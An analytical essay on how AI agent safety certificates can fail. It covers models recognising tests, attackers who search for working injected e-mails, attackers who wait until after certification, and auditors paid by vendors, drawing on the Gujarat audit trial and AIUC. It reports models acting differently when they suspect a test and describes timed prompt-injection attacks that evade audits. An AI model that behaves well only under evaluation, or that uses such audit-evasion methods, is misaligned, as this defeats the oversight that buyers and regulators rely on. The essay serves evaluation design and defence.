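Researchers agree less on whether recognising a test changes what a model does. When Anthropic adjusted Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 to suppress its remarks about tests, the model sometimes became more likely to misbehave in scenarios staged to tempt it. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that adding or removing such remarks in a model's reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising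 a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

*SayDo* has mixed evidence on whether models act more safely when they suspect a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39 percent of the others. Yet in one episode, a model noted that it was probably in a simulated test and that refusing might be the correct answer, then poured the liquid anyway because the operator had told it to. The 15-point gap may also have another cause, since an obvious hazard could lead a model to suspect a test and, independently, to refuse.

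The effect on A's certificate depends on how many test episodes the agent recognises. If it recognises 9 percent of them and never fails in those, a true failure rate of 3 percent is measured as 2.7 percent, which hardly matters. To make a true rate of 5 percent look like 1 percent, the agent would have to recognise four out of five episodes. The rates of stated awareness above are far below that, but nobody knows how often models recognise a test without saying so.

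A can make the test more realistic by hiding its attacks in a copy of the company's own mailbox. But B may not get permission to use the mailbox, and another company's agent would face different e-mails, so the results become harder to compare. An auditor with access to a model's internal activations could adjust them instead. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. An auditor who rents the model over the internet can't do this, and if A can but B can't, they are no longer running the same test.

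An easier check is to run the same tasks with two prompts, one saying the session is a test and one saying it is live. If the failure rates differ, recognizing a test affects how often this agent fails. Distinguishing a failure rate of 3 percent from one of 1.5 percent would take about 1,500 episodes with each prompt, the same number as for comparing two versions of an agent. If the rates are the same, the result is less informative, because the agent may not believe either prompt.

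### Attackers who keep searching

A clean record in 299 episodes is compatible with a failure rate of 0.1 percent. A fraudster who buys his own copy of the purchasing agent can test e-mails on it without anyone noticing. At that failure rate, he has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that works in 3,000 tries. He can then send that e-mail to every company that uses the agent, and it may work nearly every time. A's upper bound of 1 percent is still correct for the mix of e-mails in its suite, but the fraudster doesn't choose his e-mails at random from that mix.

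An auditor can search for attacks too, by letting a prober or a human team revise each e-mail after every refusal. The certificate could then state that the search found no successful attack in 3,000 attempts. This gives the company some idea of how much work a fraudster would need to do, as long as the fraudster is no better at finding attacks than the auditor.

The result of a search, however, depends on who searches. If A's team finds two successful attacks and B's finds five, B may have tested a weaker agent or hired better people. The auditors can reduce this difference by using the same prober with the same number of attempts, but then vendors can tune their agents to that prober. It is better to report the fixed suite and the search separately, and to compare auditors only on the fixed suite.

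### Attackers who wait for the certificate

Some attackers can affect the agent both during and after the test. Suppose an attacker controls the outside catalogue service that the purchasing agent gets its prices from. He can supply accurate data until A issues the certificate, then add malicious instructions.

Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, calculates how much damage this allows. The auditor treats the agent as a black box and records whether each episode contains a violation. The attacker can learn when the auditor issues the certificate, nobody can revoke it, and nobody inspects the agent afterwards. If the attacker stays inactive until then, the expected number of later violations is

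v × E[max(n − S₀, 0)]

- n is the total number of episodes, during and after the test.
- S₀ is the episode at which an unattacked agent would get its certificate.
- v is the chance of a violation in each episode once the attacker is active.
- E stands for the average over possible test results.

If the agent is certified after 299 episodes and then handles another 1,000 with v at 50 percent, the attacker can expect 500 violations. A cleverer test can't detect an attacker who stays inactive during the audit, because the record is exactly the same as it would be with no attacker. This holds even if the auditor adapts the test during the audit or makes secret random choices.

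Postponing the certificate doesn't help either. If it permits H further episodes without inspection, the attacker can add at least

H × (v − p) × (1 − γ)

violations on average, where p is the unattacked agent's failure rate and 1 − γ is the lowest acceptable chance that an unattacked agent gets a certificate. With 1,000 episodes, v at 50 percent, p at 1 percent and a 90 percent chance of certification, that is 441. A stricter test can reduce this number only by rejecting more good agents. The test's statistical guarantee remains valid, but it covers only the agent's behaviour during the test. Singh compares this to defeat devices, which made cars meet emissions limits in tests but not on the road.

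In one experiment, Singh ran a banking agent from AgentDojo through 48 short assessments, and each ended in a certificate. Singh then continued each run twice with the same four tasks, once with an attack and once without. The agent committed violations in 96 of 192 tasks with the attack and in none of the 191 completed tasks without it. The agent used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly old model, so the 50 percent rate is weak evidence about current agents. In a second experiment, with simulated robots, the attack began after the certificate was issued. In 34 of 36 episodes, the robots received commands to move too close together.

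Keeping the date of the certificate secret may not help much. In another experiment, the attacker was a language model that was given only a noisy hint before each task. The hint was "review" 80 percent of the time during the assessment and 20 percent of the time afterwards. The attacker's average estimate of the chance that the assessment was over rose from 7 percent during the assessment to 74 percent after it. The attacker caused 2.07 violations per run, compared with 1.41 when the hints were random. This difference is uncertain because some tasks had no valid outcome. Under the least favourable assumption about those tasks, it shrinks to 0.28 and could be zero.

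Random inspections catch this kind of attacker only if he stays active long enough. If K inspections happen at random times in a period of length T, and the attack lasts a time a, the probability that they all miss it is (1 − a/T)^K. Four inspections in 90 days miss a five-day attack 80 percent of the time and a 30-day attack 20 percent of the time. An attacker who can wait until after the last inspection avoids them all.

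Singh proposes to keep monitoring the agent and make the certificate revocable. The monitor compares the results with a reference failure rate and a range of higher rates. It permanently stops the agent once the results are, on average, 20 times as likely under the higher rates as under the reference rate. Violations fell from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 tasks even when the attacker knew the rule and could see the monitor's current value. There were no false alarms in 48 runs without an attack. However, the agent completed only about half as many tasks. At the original rate of one violation per two tasks, that alone would have reduced violations to 6.1, so most of the reduction came from the agent doing less work.

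A company that can't afford 3.81 frauds needs to block dangerous payments before they happen, for example by requiring a clerk's approval for new bank details. Monitoring also makes certificates harder to compare. Two agents with identical test results may have different certificate statuses six months later because one had more customers and attracted more attacks. Buyers should compare the original test results separately from the record of revocations.

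An auditor could also avoid false certificates by issuing none. This happened in FleetSecGym, an in-house simulation that Singh ran before the robot experiments. In 31,000 episodes, the simulated auditor issued no certificates, because it examined each possible attack mechanism at most 13 times and a certificate required 23 observations. It therefore gave no false assurance, which met the target of at most 5 percent, but it missed the target of certifying at least 80 percent of clean systems.

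Auditor A would have the same problem if it ran only 200 episodes with a limit of 1 percent. Even an agent with no failures would have an upper bound of 1.5 percent, so A would certify no agents and could truthfully advertise that it had never certified an unsafe one. A low rate of false certificates is informative only together with the share of safe agents that the auditor certifies. Proficiency tests with reference agents can measure both.

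Singh's mathematical argument is convincing where its assumptions hold, but there is limited evidence that real attackers behave this way. Singh ran every experiment in simulation, with attacks installed in advance, is the paper's only author, and has not released the code or data. OpenAI's account of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face describes agents that reasoned about how an evaluation would grade them, but Singh points out that the account doesn't show agents waiting for a certificate before they misbehave.

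### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

The best evidence on lenient auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit by an outside firm that they choose and pay. The rules required auditors to be recertified every two years, barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off auditors who submitted inaccurate reports. Even so, plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors with good reputations had largely given up auditing because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

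*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial with 473 plants. In 2009 and 2010, the researchers changed the audit system for 233 of them. They assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Outside experts repeated the measurements after a random 20 percent of visits, usually within about a week. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors by accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate third to 52,500 for the most accurate.

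They also had experts check the measurements at plants in the old system. The table shows the share of readings for particulates, a form of air pollution, that lay between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit:

| | Auditors' readings | Back-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant chose and paid the auditor | 73% | 19% | 54 points |
| Random assignment and central payment | 39% | 14% | 25 points |

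The back-checks showed that the true readings were generally higher and didn't cluster under the limit, so plants cleaning up just enough to comply can't be the main explanation for the readings just under it. The new system roughly halved the gap, and the plants in it reduced their pollution. By contrast, preliminary results from a separate experiment showed that raising government inspections from two to four a year had no significant effect on pollution.

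The trial can't show which change mattered most, because the same plants got all of them. Higher pay alone may have helped by letting auditors afford to take the measurements. The reform did not eliminate misreporting, and a gap of 25 points remained.

A sharp pass mark could put auditors of AI agents under similar pressure. In a test with 200 episodes and a limit of 5 percent, an agent passes with four failures but not with five. Suppose an agent fails five episodes, but in one of them it cancelled the payment a minute later. If auditor A decides that this episode doesn't count, the vendor gets a certificate instead of a rejection. With a continuous score, the same decision changes the failure rate from 2.5 to 2 percent, and few vendors would switch auditors over that.

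An overseer who collects every audit, including failed ones, can look for clusters just inside the pass mark. Suppose 20 audits ended with exactly four failures and two with exactly five. If both results were equally likely, a split that uneven would happen about one time in 8,000. The cluster could be a sign of manipulation, but vendors may also have improved their agents until they just passed, so the overseer needs back-checks to tell which happened.

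Audits of agents should be easier to back-check than audits of factories, because auditors can keep complete records. If an outside body checks a random 20 percent of audits, an auditor who falsifies ten audits has about an 11 percent chance that none of the ten will be checked. The outside body should rerun some episodes as well as regrade the transcripts, since regrading can't reveal that the auditor used a weak prober.

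Random assignment also makes auditors easier to compare, unlike most of the countermeasures against tuning and test recognition. If auditor A passes 60 percent of 50 randomly assigned agents and auditor B passes 80 percent of another 50, chance would produce a gap that large only about 3 percent of the time. If vendors had chosen the auditors, B might have passed more agents because it attracted better ones. The main drawback of random assignment is that an auditor who specialises in payment systems might receive a coding agent. The overseer can limit this by drawing only from auditors qualified for the type of agent.

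### A market of licensed verifiers

California's voluntary framework for Independent Verification Organizations resembles proposals by Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom and by Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Scholl summarises and criticises their shared idea in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. The government sets the safety outcomes developers must achieve and licenses private verifiers to check them. Developers who opt in get partial protection from liability. A verifier that fails to ensure the outcomes can lose its licence.

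Supporters expect competition between verifiers to improve the science of measuring AI safety. Freedman also argues that independent verifiers could separate technical facts from political decisions about what to require of developers. Hadfield and Clark's version would let a verifier impose meaningful penalties on a developer. Without that power, a verifier's strongest sanction is to drop the developer, which means losing the fees the developer pays.

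Scholl objects that verifiers would compete to be fast, cheap and lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank could go to another agency if an employee of the first thought a package didn't deserve the top rating. The agencies had government approval too. Strictness would have lost them customers at once, while any penalties for leniency would come years later and be too small to threaten their survival. Scholl adds that some buyers of AI might also prefer a lenient verifier, because others would bear much of the harm.

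Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from choosing the most lenient one, but Scholl argues that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to drive innovation.

The Gujarat trial supports Scholl's worry about licensing, since the auditors there misreported despite the threat of losing their licences. It also suggests a partial answer to the objection about competition, because auditors with randomly assigned plants could still earn more by being more accurate, so they had something to compete for. An overseer of agent verifiers could likewise base part of the verifiers' fees on how many known frauds they catch, and how many honest payments they wrongly flag, in proficiency tests. This would reward finding known failures but not new ones, so the overseer would have to pay separately for new attacks that other verifiers can reproduce.

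### An insurer that issues certificates

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, roles that these proposals assign to different organisations. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates conflicts of interest at every step, and considers the credit rating agencies the closest precedent. The accredited auditors also have a conflict of interest, because vendors choose them and they compete for repeat business.

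AIUC's founders reply that AIUC itself would bear the losses on certified agents. This is a reasonable argument, and it distinguishes AIUC from the rating agencies, which did not insure the loans they rated. An insurer that pays for failures wants tests that predict them, and the claims it receives could eventually show which tests do.

The incentive has limits, though. Suppose AIUC earns $50,000 a year from a vendor, and the policy pays at most $1 million. If each failure leads to a full claim, certifying a doubtful agent is profitable if the chance of a failure is below 5 percent a year. If the failure costs the vendor's customers $10 million, AIUC doesn't bear the other $9 million. AIUC could also charge more to insure a riskier agent, which would protect AIUC but wouldn't warn a buyer who sees only the certificate. The incentive is even weaker if other insurers cover part of the losses.

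AIUC's central testing makes its certificates easier to compare, but a mistake in its method would affect all of them. A buyer should therefore ask how much of an insurance claim AIUC itself would pay, and whether anyone outside the company has repeated its tests.
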